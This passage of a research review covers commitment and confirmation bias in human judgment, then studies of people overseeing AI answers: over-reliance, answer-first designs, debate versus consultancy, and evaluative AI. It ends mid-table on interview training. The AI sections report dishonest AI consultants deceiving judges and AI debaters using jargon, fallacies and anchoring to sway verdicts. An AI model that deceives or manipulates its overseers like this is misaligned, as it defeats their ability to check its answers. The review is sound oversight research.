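The unsigned sheet worked as well as the signed one, even though the experimenters had said they wouldn't collect it. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students felt others could see anything they had written in ink. The erasable pad, which convinced students that nobody else would ever know what they had written, had a smaller effect. The pad may have worked mainly by stopping students from misremembering what they had first thought.

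Commitment helped these students because their first answers were nearly always right and the group's were wrong. A student who had misjudged a line would presumably have resisted a correct group too. Each version of the experiment had only 11 to 15 students, so small differences between the rows mean little.

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) studied how people think about a position once they have taken it. They asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Everyone rated each policy and wrote down their private thoughts about it, half of them rating first and half writing first. Some believed all their answers were anonymous. The rest expected to defend their ratings in a recorded conversation with another participant, whose views were liberal, conservative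 or unknown.

The researchers scored the complexity of each person's thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who simply called the death penalty barbaric scored 1. Someone who felt that certain crimes deserved it but worried about executing the innocent scored 3.

| Expected audience | Thoughts written before the rating | Thoughts written after the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| A person of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
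| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who expected to discuss their views with a partner whose opinion they didn't know anticipated objections and took them into account, if they hadn't yet stated a view. People who expected the same conversation after giving their ratings had simpler thoughts than those who had answered anonymously, and mostly listed reasons why they were right. Tetlock and colleagues call this defensive bolstering. Stating a view anonymously did not simplify people's thoughts, though the researchers had expected it to.

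In an interview published by Government Executive (2017), Tetlock linked this response to being accountable for something you can't change. The participants were in that position because their partners were going to receive the ratings. Everyone who expected a conversation knew about it before giving any ratings. So to think carefully, people needed both a warning that they would have to justify themselves and time to organise their thoughts before they took a stand.

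The largest gap in the table is about two-thirds of a point on a seven-point scale. The scores measure how many considerations a person connects, not whether the person is right. The experiment also can't show whether people had persuaded themselves or were rehearsing for the conversation. Tetlock and colleagues think both may be true.

Thinking first had a drawback too. On a scale where 7 is the most liberal, people who wrote their thoughts first gave an average rating of 5.5 when they expected to meet a liberal and 4.4 when they expected a conservative, compared with 4.8 when they expected nobody. People who gave their ratings first didn't shift significantly towards either audience. As with the lines, answering early made people less likely to tell others what they wanted to hear.

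Lawyers and salespeople have to persuade an audience, which is a narrower task than justifying a view. *A Recipe for Bias* (O'Brien, 2009) tested the effect of having to persuade on 123 people who read a mock police file about a fatal shooting. The early pages pointed to Bill Briggs, whom the victim had fired. He had no alibi, and a shop clerk hesitantly identified him as a man who had bought cigarettes nearby. Later pages added more evidence against Briggs but also gave reasons to doubt his guilt: the shooting had probably happened an hour later than the police thought, and the victim's nephew had a gambling problem and stood to inherit a fortune. Everyone named a suspect halfway through the file.

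One group expected to record a five-minute argument that other participants would rate for persuasiveness. Compared with people without this task, they interpreted ambiguous evidence as more incriminating and wanted the police to follow more leads about Briggs. They also adjusted their opinions on general matters to fit the case against him. The general statements in the questionnaire included one about how far to trust a witness who picks someone out of a line-up.

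O'Brien repeated the experiment with 96 people but didn't ask anyone to name a suspect. The group that expected to persuade others was still biased against Briggs, though on fewer measures. People can therefore start building a case for a position they have never stated.

In separate experiments, O'Brien found that students who named a suspect halfway through the case file were more biased towards confirming that person's guilt than students who hadn't. According to *The Butler Did It, of Course!*, a summary of this work, nearly everyone who had to name a suspect chose the obvious one, and they still tended to suspect him after a stronger suspect appeared.

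### Choosing before all the evidence is in

A police file is open to interpretation, and people who have named a suspect may not want to look inconsistent. Researchers at several laboratories have looked for the same bias in judgments about numbers and dots, where people have little reason to care which answer is right.

In *Decisions reduce sensitivity to subsequent information*, Bronfman and colleagues (2015) had people watch a sequence of numbers and estimate its average. On some trials, people also had to make a choice about the average partway through. The numbers they saw after choosing had less influence on their final estimates, which became less accurate. In a second experiment with visual evidence, making a choice left people less likely to revise it.

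After making a choice, people can lean towards what they chose, or they can pay less attention to everything that follows. Bronfman and colleagues found that reduced attention fitted people's estimates better. Suppose the first half of a sequence averages 54, and a person says that the numbers are running above 50. If the second half averages 46, the overall average is 50, but a person who gives the second half only 60% as much weight as the first will estimate 51. If the second half averages 58 instead, the overall average is 56, but the same person will estimate 55.5. The first estimate is too high and the second is too low because the person gives later numbers less weight whether or not they support the choice. Someone who always leaned one point towards "high" would estimate 51 and 57, which are both too high.

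Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2018), in *Confirmation bias through selective overweighting of choice-consistent evidence*, found that the neglect is also selective, with later evidence influencing people more when it agreed with their first choice than when it contradicted it. *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence* (2021) confirmed the general loss of sensitivity in the number task and found it in a visual task too. The two effects are compatible because people can give less weight to everything they see after a choice and still give the least weight to evidence that contradicts it.

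Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, investigated where in the brain evidence against a person's choice loses its influence. Thirty people watched twelve discs appear one after another and estimated the centre of the area they came from. After six discs, they said whether that centre was to the left or right of a line. The next few discs had more influence on the final estimate when they fell on the chosen side. Brain recordings showed that visual areas registered discs on the other side just as precisely, but that this information contributed less to the estimate. Park and colleagues conclude that people may be able to correct the bias deliberately, since the brain hasn't lost the evidence.

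Making a choice may also change which evidence people look at. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, people chose between two options and could then look at both again before making a final decision. They spent more time looking at the option they had already chosen, especially if they were confident, and this made them more likely to keep a wrong answer. The effect disappeared when the experimenters decided what people saw. So a first choice doesn't distort later judgment in every task, and some of the harm may come from letting people control which evidence they see after choosing.

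These results show that people can neglect contradicting evidence even when they have no reputation to protect. They don't show how strong the bias would be in a police investigation, because a trial with twelve discs is over quickly and nobody loses anything by getting it wrong.

### Being given a side

People assigned a side also come to see the evidence differently, even though they haven't chosen that side or stated a view. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the file of a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they tried to agree on a settlement. Before negotiating, each student privately predicted what a judge would award, and earned a bonus if the prediction was accurate.

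Some students learned their role before they read the file. The motorcyclists in this group predicted awards about $18,600 higher than the drivers did, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. The other students learned their role only after reading the file and making their predictions. In this group, the two sides' predictions differed by about $6,900, and 6% of pairs failed to settle.

Both groups had a side by the time they negotiated, so having a side can't explain why one group settled less often. Babcock and colleagues think the students who knew their role before reading the file read it selectively. But the other group had also written down an estimate while they were still neutral. Those students may have settled more often partly because they were reluctant to abandon a fair figure, in which case an early commitment helped them.

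Experienced arguers show the same bias. At international debating competitions, organisers assign sides at random shortly before each debate. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed debaters after they had learned their side but before they spoke. The debaters' beliefs about relevant facts had shifted towards their side, even though they could earn money for accurate answers. They were also more willing to donate to charities that fitted their side, and overconfident that their side had the better case. They knew that their side had been assigned at random and that they might have to argue the reverse in a later round.

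For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who are supposed to be neutral, to assess how dangerous certain offenders were. All the experts saw the same files, but some believed the prosecution had hired them and others believed the defence had. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, with a gap between the groups of up to 0.85 standard deviations. With a gap that large, a typical prosecution expert would score an offender higher than about 80% of the defence experts would.

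The gap was wider on a checklist of psychopathic traits than on a scale based mostly on facts such as age and past convictions. The checklist requires judgments about matters such as remorse, which gives experts more freedom to favour a side.

Arguing for a position can move people's attitudes towards it, even when they didn't choose to argue for it. Cognitive dissonance, an influential theory, predicts a larger change when they do choose. According to the theory, people who freely agree to say something they don't believe feel uncomfortable and change their belief to match, whereas people acting under orders have an excuse. Vaidis and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction on 4,898 people in 39 laboratories in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. People who wrote an essay against their own view moved towards the essay's position, compared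 with people who wrote about something neutral. They moved about as much when the experimenters had told them to write it as when they had been free to refuse, so the study detected no added effect of choice.

### One-sided arguers and separate judges

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), the psychologists Mercier and Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved for persuading other people and evaluating their arguments. On this view, this one-sidedness is an efficient division of labour rather than a defect. If two people disagree, each can look for the best reasons on one side and leave the other person to find the flaws. This is quicker than both people building both cases, and it works as long as people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own.

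*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) provides perhaps the best evidence that taking a position affects people's later reasoning. In its experiment, people solved logic problems and gave reasons for their answers. Later they saw the same problems again, along with somebody else's answer and argument, and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers secretly presented people's own answer and argument as the other person's, and told them that they had originally given a different answer.

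More than half of the people who didn't notice the swap rejected the argument they had written themselves a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject it if it was wrong, so they weren't simply hostile to anything they thought came from someone else.

However, the swap led these people to believe they had already given the other answer, so some of them may have been defending a position they had never taken. The experiment shows that people treat an argument differently when they think it is someone else's, but it can't fully separate better judgment from loyalty to an answer.

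Group problem-solving also supports the theory. In *Collaborative Reasoning*, Moshman and Geil (1998) gave people four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and asked which cards they had to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most people pick the vowel and the even number, which could confirm the rule, and overlook the odd number, which could refute it. In the study, 9% of people working alone got the puzzle right, compared with 75% of groups of five or six.

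A group can do well on this puzzle because anyone who sees the answer can prove it. To correct someone who insists on the even number, they only have to point out that a consonant on the back wouldn't break the rule. Political questions rarely have such proofs, and at the debating tournaments, hearing the other side's arguments didn't bring the debaters' beliefs closer together. But the debaters were all still trying to win, and Mercier and Sperber would expect listeners with no side to defend to do better. Their theory is compatible with everything that O'Brien and Babcock and colleagues found. It predicts that advocates will be biased, but that this will do little harm if someone else hears both cases and decides. O'Brien worried about prosecutors because they have to be both advocate and decision-maker. They must argue for a conviction, but they must also decide whom to charge and hand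 over evidence that helps the defence.

### Considering the opposite

When nobody else is available to find the flaws, people can try to find them themselves. The standard technique, from Lord, Lepper and Preston's *Considering the Opposite* (1984), is to ask whether you would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. In the experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read studies about whether it deters murder, and each side found fault with the study it disliked. Asking people to be fair and objective didn't help, but the bias largely disappeared when they had to ask themselves this question.

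Looking for weaknesses in a position has also helped people who have already taken a side. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff used the motorcycle case again and asked some students to list the weaknesses in their own position before they negotiated. The gap between the two sides' predictions fell from about $22,000 to less than $5,000, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. Telling students about the bias had no such effect.

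O'Brien got a similar result with the police file. Some people who named a suspect halfway through then had to explain why that person might be innocent, and they ended up no more biased than people who had never named a suspect. Asking people for two more suspects didn't help, probably because they could list more names without looking for problems with their first choice.

Results from more realistic tasks are weaker. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues tested a method in which people compare each piece of evidence with several competing explanations. It reduced bias only in people with no professional experience of analysis, although it was designed for professional analysts.

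The largest recent test on police also had mixed results. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026) gave 293 current and future German police officers the facts of a Dutch murder case in which a court had convicted an innocent man. The officers first either named the most likely culprit or described two ways the crime could have happened. They then received new evidence that left the man at most seven minutes to find two children, attack them and escape. Half then listed ways the new evidence supported their earlier answer, and the other half listed ways it contradicted that answer.

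Neither instruction changed how guilty the officers thought the man was. But officers who had looked for contradictions proposed more next steps that could prove them wrong, and those who had described what happened proposed more steps based on the evidence. Such steps might eventually clear an innocent suspect in a real investigation, but the experiment ended before the officers could take any.

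The instructions may have had little bias to remove. In a pilot study, 36 people who read only the opening facts rated the man's guilt at 51 out of 100 on average and an unknown attacker's at 41, but that difference was too uncertain to show that they suspected him more. Lenz and colleagues report the same weakness in several earlier studies that found no benefit. They also describe an experiment by Maegherman and colleagues in which people who tried to refute their own verdict paid more attention to evidence of innocence, although their views of the defendant's guilt didn't change on average. A written exercise reduced bias in one study but did not when its inventor tested it again with a colleague.

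Asking people to consider the opposite seems to work best when they have to argue against a specific position they hold. Having them think up alternatives or warning them about bias is less useful. Considering the opposite also changes what people look for more reliably than what they conclude.

### Which effects need a motive

Defensive bolstering seems to need an audience. Tetlock and colleagues didn't find it in people who gave their views anonymously. They cite a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which people played administrators whose policy was failing. Those with little job security and a sceptical board of directors, who had something to lose by admitting a mistake, committed the most additional money to the policy.

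If people are biased because they want to avoid blame, then changing what they can be blamed for should reduce the bias. O'Brien describes research in which people who had to justify how they made a decision weighed the alternatives more thoroughly, and clung to the decision less, than people who had to justify its outcome. But she couldn't reproduce this in either of her studies, where people who expected their methods to be assessed were no less biased than people who expected no assessment. She suspects that they had too little at stake, and that without training they didn't know which methods were good.

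When people are assigned a side, their bias seems to come from the goal they have taken on, since they made no prior choice that could explain it. The negotiators and debaters stayed biased even though they could earn money for accurate predictions or beliefs. Murrie and colleagues' experts were also biased, though they had nothing to gain from their scores. An expert who hopes for more work from the same lawyers would have something to gain.

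In the perceptual experiments, making a simple judgment is enough to bias people's later estimates, even when they have no audience to impress or side to defend. *Post-decision biases reveal a self-consistency principle in perceptual inference* (2018) asked people whether a set of lines tilted clockwise or anticlockwise from a marker, then asked them to reproduce the angle. Their estimates were too far from the marker, as if they had treated their uncertain judgment as an established fact.

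A judgment can affect how people weigh later evidence even if they didn't make it themselves. In part of the experiment by Park and colleagues, people received a hint about whether the centre was on the left or right, instead of choosing for themselves. They again gave more weight to discs that agreed with the hint, but the effect was weaker than after a choice, even though the hints were more reliable. On the trials used for this comparison, the hints were right 67% of the time and people's own choices 59%.

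This kind of bias may disappear once a person gives up the first answer. In *Categorical judgments do not modify sensory representations in working memory* (2021), people learned when their first judgment was wrong and had to reverse it before giving an estimate. Their estimates showed no bias toward the mistaken judgment. But the feedback made it easy to give up the first answer, and someone who has named a suspect in a murder case rarely gets feedback that clear.

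Deutsch and Gerard's experiment gives a rough idea of how the two causes can combine. Students who sat behind partitions followed the group about a third less often when they wrote an answer that nobody else would see, and about three-quarters less often when they wrote one that others might see.

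## People judging an AI that has already announced its answer

A reviewer who reads "the program is correct" before any reasons can check the reasons one by one or, much more quickly, judge whether the AI is usually right. Researchers call it over-reliance when people follow an AI's wrong advice on a question they would have answered better alone. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, attribute this to the effort of checking. In their view, people form a general opinion of the AI's competence and follow or ignore its advice accordingly, so the mere presence of an explanation can increase their trust.

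### Explanations for right and wrong answers

Many developers hoped that explanations would help people notice an AI's mistakes. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with 1,626 people, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Earlier studies had used AIs that were much more accurate than the people they advised, so people could do well by always following the AI's advice. Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, 84% for the reviews and 65% for the logic questions.

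Everyone who got help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted text in the review or a short argument for the answer. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

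The AI's explanations made people more likely to agree with it. On the beer reviews and logic questions, this improved people's accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. Average accuracy may not show the harm, because if the AI is right 84% of the time, a two-point gain when it is right offsets a ten-point loss when it is wrong.

On the book reviews, however, explanations helped people reject the AI's wrong answers about 5 percentage points more often. Most of those mistakes were easy to spot, and participants found out after each review whether they had been right, so they may have learned to distrust the AI. Someone supervising a system that knows more than they do would have neither advantage.

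### Asking the judge to answer first

If hearing the AI's answer first is the problem, judges could commit to their own answer before hearing it. Buçinca and colleagues tried this with 199 people, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photographs of meals and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, suggested both and explained its suggestions.

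Some people saw the suggestion immediately. To make the others think, the researchers had them either answer first and then revise if they wished, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient.

| Help from the AI | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% |
| Immediate suggestion and explanation | 56% | 8% |
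| Suggestion and explanation with an obstacle | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the obstacles cut the share of people who picked the same wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%. That is a large improvement, but these people still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people with an obstacle probably did slightly worse when the AI was right.

The three obstacles didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy mental effort, who presumably need the obstacle least.

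In a longer experiment by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), reported in *Confirmation Bias*, people still deferred to the AI after giving their own answers first. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers estimated the probability that each of two answers was correct. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimates. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a last estimate.

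GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After their research, people were right on 74%, or 73% if they also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Each person spent about 16 hours on research, and they were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, though by less than in its right ones. One participant wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." Others became more confident because they found nothing that contradicted GPT-4.

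Finding no error is some evidence that an answer is right, so a rise in confidence isn't always a mistake. Suppose the research would expose half of GPT-4's wrong answers and would never count against a right one. A person who starts at 75% confidence and finds no error should go up to 86%. But when the answer is wrong, the person finds the error half the time and drops to zero, so their average confidence in wrong answers should fall to 43%. Someone who weighs evidence correctly should become less confident in wrong answers on average, but these participants became more confident.

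Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. People may have treated support for any part of GPT-4's explanation as support for its conclusion. The list of research questions didn't help much, since experts thought only 39% of the questions about GPT-4's wrong answers would lead a non-expert towards the truth. But everyone who did the research saw GPT-4's answer first, so the experiment can't show how much of the error came from seeing it. The topics were also hard enough that some people might have misread the evidence anyway.

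Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a language model did better than either the model or people working alone. On the factual questions, people were most accurate when they didn't ask the model anything, and longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy beats the model alone only as long as people can answer some questions that the model gets wrong.

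### One adviser or two opponents

In consultancy, a judge has a single adviser and has to find out what that adviser is leaving out. Michael and colleagues compared consultancy with debate in 2023. The advisers in both were mostly student debaters from New York University, standing in for future AI systems. They argued about short stories that the judge hadn't read, and a program verified their quotations. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

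Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from the consultant. Consultants quoted more of the story per round than two debaters did together, and consultancies lasted longer. The judges therefore had plenty of evidence, but a dishonest consultant chose it, whereas in a debate the opponent can quote the passage that matters.

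The comparison wasn't fully controlled. The researchers started running debates in February 2023 but didn't develop the consultancy format until June, and the group of debaters changed in between. With GPT-4 in place of the students, judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. In the consultancies, they were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 was lying and 74% when it was telling the truth, because GPT-4 was bad at defending false answers. The training experiments by Wen and colleagues suggest that this weakness doesn't last once a developer rewards a model for being convincing.

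The judges in these sessions nearly always started close to 50% because they knew nothing about the stories. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) sought judges with strong opinions, recruiting 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges decided whether claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical masks. They answered before and after questioning either a GPT-4o consultant with an assigned side or two GPT-4o debaters.

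Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, over 448 consultancies. The consultancy average changed little because many shifts in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant's answer | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 90% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 75% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49% |
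| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 19% |

Overall, judges accepted 84% of the consultants' right answers and 63% of their wrong ones. Rahman and colleagues say that judges often resisted when a consultant disagreed with them, but about half of the judges who had already recorded the right answer gave it up when a consultant argued against it.

Consultants made judges who accepted the consensus 7.5 points less accurate and sceptical judges 5 points more accurate. Debate improved both groups by about 7 points. Among sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy could be due to chance (p = 0.2), so the evidence favouring debate comes mostly from the judges who accepted the consensus.

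For their October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which most people have weaker opinions. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research into them. Claude Opus 4.5 made the arguments, and each judge took part in one session. Judges could question the consultants but only read the debates.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
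|---|---|---|
| Judges | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.25% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.75% |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |

The consultants persuaded judges to change right and wrong answers about equally often. The debates changed about a third of the wrong answers but only a tenth of the right ones. Yet judges' average confidence rose more after consultancies (from 57 to 73 out of 100) than after debates (from 58 to 68).

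The gain from debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028, after correcting for the number of tests), but its size is uncertain. The debate group started below 50%, so guessing at random would also have raised its score, to about 50%. However, random guessers would have abandoned half of their right answers, and these judges kept most of theirs. With 92 judges, the final score of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it isn't clearly better than guessing. The nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance.

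Pooling verdicts seemed to improve accuracy. Carro and colleagues put judges who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted their votes by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

Weaker AI models didn't reliably benefit from the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and that these models already knew most of the facts. That would explain why a model didn't improve, but not why it got worse. The researchers suspect that the small models couldn't evaluate the arguments, and that Claude Sonnet 4 may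 have been too close in ability to the debaters to gain much from them.

### When the opponent's reply isn't enough

An opponent can point out a missing fact but may not be able to undo the effect of style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one written debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. Language models wrote 68 debates about four stories. In 64 of them, one side used a technique meant to exploit a bias in the judge: longer speeches, technical jargon, fallacious arguments, or an attempt to anchor the judge on information introduced early. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

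These techniques shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four individual techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but the study had too few judges to establish an effect for any one of them. The researchers had rewritten each debate until its technique changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary jargon or long speeches may have less effect. Training a debater to win would similarly select for effective techniques.

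Only 30% of participants could say which side had used a technique. Those who could were less likely to choose that side (48%, compared with 63% for everyone else). Warning judges about particular techniques might help, though people who notice them may just be better judges.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap could mean that people favour the first speaker, which would be the opposite of what Carro and colleagues found in 2025 with an AI judge. It could also mean that two of the mysteries were harder, because that side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two. Averaged over all four stories, judges were right about 52% of the time, so even with an opponent present they learned little about who was guilty.

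### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed that an AI helping someone make a decision should give evidence for and against each option the person is considering and leave the choice to them, without announcing an answer. He calls this evaluative AI. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, contrasts evaluative AI with the usual approach, which it calls "recommend and defend".

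An evaluative AI would give the reviewer evidence for and against the payments program, without a verdict to defer to. It might say that the program passes all 400 tests, but that none of them includes two payments with the same timestamp, so a fault there could go unnoticed. The reviewer would then have a reason to test that case.

*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool that shows which features of an image count for and against a diagnosis the user is considering. Its developers demonstrated it on images of skin cancer. The tool calculates each feature's weight of evidence, which depends on how much more likely the feature is if the diagnosis is right than if it is wrong. For example, a feature that is four times as likely in melanoma as in other conditions is evidence for melanoma, while one that is equally likely in both is not evidence either way.

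Bansal and colleagues showed some participants an explanation for each of the AI's top two answers instead of only its first choice. In a pilot with beer reviews, this reduced the harm when the AI was wrong but also reduced the benefit when it was right. In the main study, it made no significant difference to overall accuracy, and fewer people found the explanations useful.

In an experiment reported in a longer version of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. Half first read arguments for both possible answers. The conversations then moved this group less towards the model's answer. Someone who started at 50% would have ended at about 74% on average, compared with 83% in the other group. The group that read both arguments was also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, as Miller would hope.

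Across all the questions, though, they were right 73% of the time and the other group 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone was right 75% of the time. The probabilities people stated after reading both arguments were also less accurate on average. Neither experiment really tested Miller's proposal, because Bansal and colleagues displayed the AI's recommendation and Recchia and colleagues gave people a button to ask for it.

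The main objection to the proposal is that a recommendation from an accurate AI is useful. People in the experiment with GPT-3.5 were right only 55% of the time before they talked to it, so balanced evidence would have had to help them a great deal to match simply accepting its answers. Suppose an AI judges 95 of 100 programs correctly, and a reviewer who sees only balanced evidence is right 70% of the time, whether or not the program works. The reviewer will catch three or four of the AI's five mistakes but also overrule it on about 28 programs where it was right. A company that just wants to know which programs work would do better to accept the AI's answers. Balanced evidence may still be the better choice for a developer who is looking for the AI's mistakes and can afford to have an expert examine every disagreement.

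Weighing evidence also takes longer than reading a verdict. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* acknowledges that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer simple recommendations. Miller himself accepts that recommendations may be better when someone has to make decisions at scale, as a developer does when training a model requires verdicts on thousands of answers.

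In a debate with assigned sides, the judge gets a case for each answer without being told which one the AI believes. But Recchia and colleagues expect that, in practice, people overseeing a capable system will often know or guess its answer and will trust that answer before hearing any arguments. For example, someone reviewing a program the AI wrote can assume the AI would say it works.

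## Interviews, forensic laboratories and preregistered studies

Police interviewers, forensic examiners and researchers, like people who hear an AI's answer before its arguments, can let what they see first shape how they read everything else. Some address this by controlling the order of information, so that someone has to put something on record before seeing the most important part.

| Practice | Who commits | To what | Before seeing | Can they change it? |
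|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic use of evidence | The suspect | An account of what they did | The interviewer's evidence | Yes, but the change looks suspicious |
| Sequential unmasking | The forensic examiner | A reading of the crime-scene trace | The suspect's sample | Yes, if the examiner documents it |
| Preregistration | The researcher | Hypotheses and analyses | The data | Yes, but they should disclose it |

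### Suspects who talk before they see the evidence

Experience doesn't seem to make police officers good at spotting lies. Hartwig (2005), in *Interrogating to detect deception and truth*, asked 30 officers with an average of almost 22 years' service to question students who might have taken part in a mock drug deal. The officers, who could run the interviews however they liked, judged 56.7% of the students correctly. They did no better when they watched a colleague's interview on video.

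Interviewers often begin by laying out their evidence, and some police manuals recommend it. This gives a guilty suspect a chance to invent an innocent explanation that fits the evidence. Hartwig and her colleagues developed a technique called the strategic use of evidence. The interviewer first asks for a free account, then asks specific questions about the evidence without revealing it, and discloses it only at the end. If a witness saw the suspect's car near the crime scene, the interviewer asks whether the suspect has a car, what it looks like and where they drove it that day.

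Liars tend to contradict the evidence in these interviews because they are trying to avoid anything incriminating. In the free account, they leave out the crime scene. When asked directly, they must either admit something that could count against them or deny something the interviewer may be able to prove. If they think the police know little, denial looks safer. Innocent suspects usually see no reason to hide that they were there. When Hartwig asked mock suspects about their strategies, the innocent ones most often said they had told the truth as it happened, and many believed their innocence would show.

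In the first test of late disclosure, some students stole money from a briefcase in a shop, while others touched the same briefcase during a harmless task there. Witness statements and fingerprints therefore couldn't identify the thieves on their own. Other students watched the interviews and were right about who was lying 61.7% of the time when the interviewer disclosed the evidence late, compared with 42.9% when the interviewer disclosed it at the start. When the evidence came first, liars contradicted it as rarely as truth-tellers did. Even with late disclosure, accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

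A better version of the questioning had a much larger effect. Hartwig and her colleagues gave half of 82 police trainees about three hours of training, then had each trainee interview one suspect in a similar mock theft. Trained interviewers judged 35 of 41 suspects correctly (85.4%), compared with 23 of 41 (56.1%) for untrained interviewers. The training taught them to ask questions that would draw out contradictions, and included nothing about body language. Liars contradicted the evidence more when a trained interviewer questioned them, but truth-tellers did not, and trained interviewers used the contradictions in their verdicts. They also believed 85% of innocent suspects, while untrained interviewers believed only 57%.

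Later research supports the effect on what liars say, though its size is uncertain. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) updated a 2014 analysis by Hartwig and colleagues. It found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more than innocent ones did, and that they did so more when interviewers disclosed it late or gradually rather than early. But there were signs that smaller studies tended to find larger effects, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results aren't published.

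Gradual disclosure also shows that the suspect's account is binding because changing it counts against the suspect, though nothing prevents the change. Li, Granhag and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language model based AI suspects to train strategic use of evidence*, taught interviewers to begin with something vague, such as having information that the suspect was near a certain street. The interviewer might then name the exact address, and finally reveal that the information is surveillance footage. A liar can then keep denying being there, which contradicts the evidence, or change the story, which contradicts the earlier account.

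The 78 interviewers in this experiment were ordinary people in China. One group had no training, one received instructions, and one received instructions and then practised on two AI-simulated suspects. Everyone then interviewed a human playing a suspect.

| Training | Liars identified | Truth-tellers identified | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 46.2% |
| Instructions | 10 of 13 | 6 of 13 | 61.5% |
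| Instructions and practice | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 88.5% |

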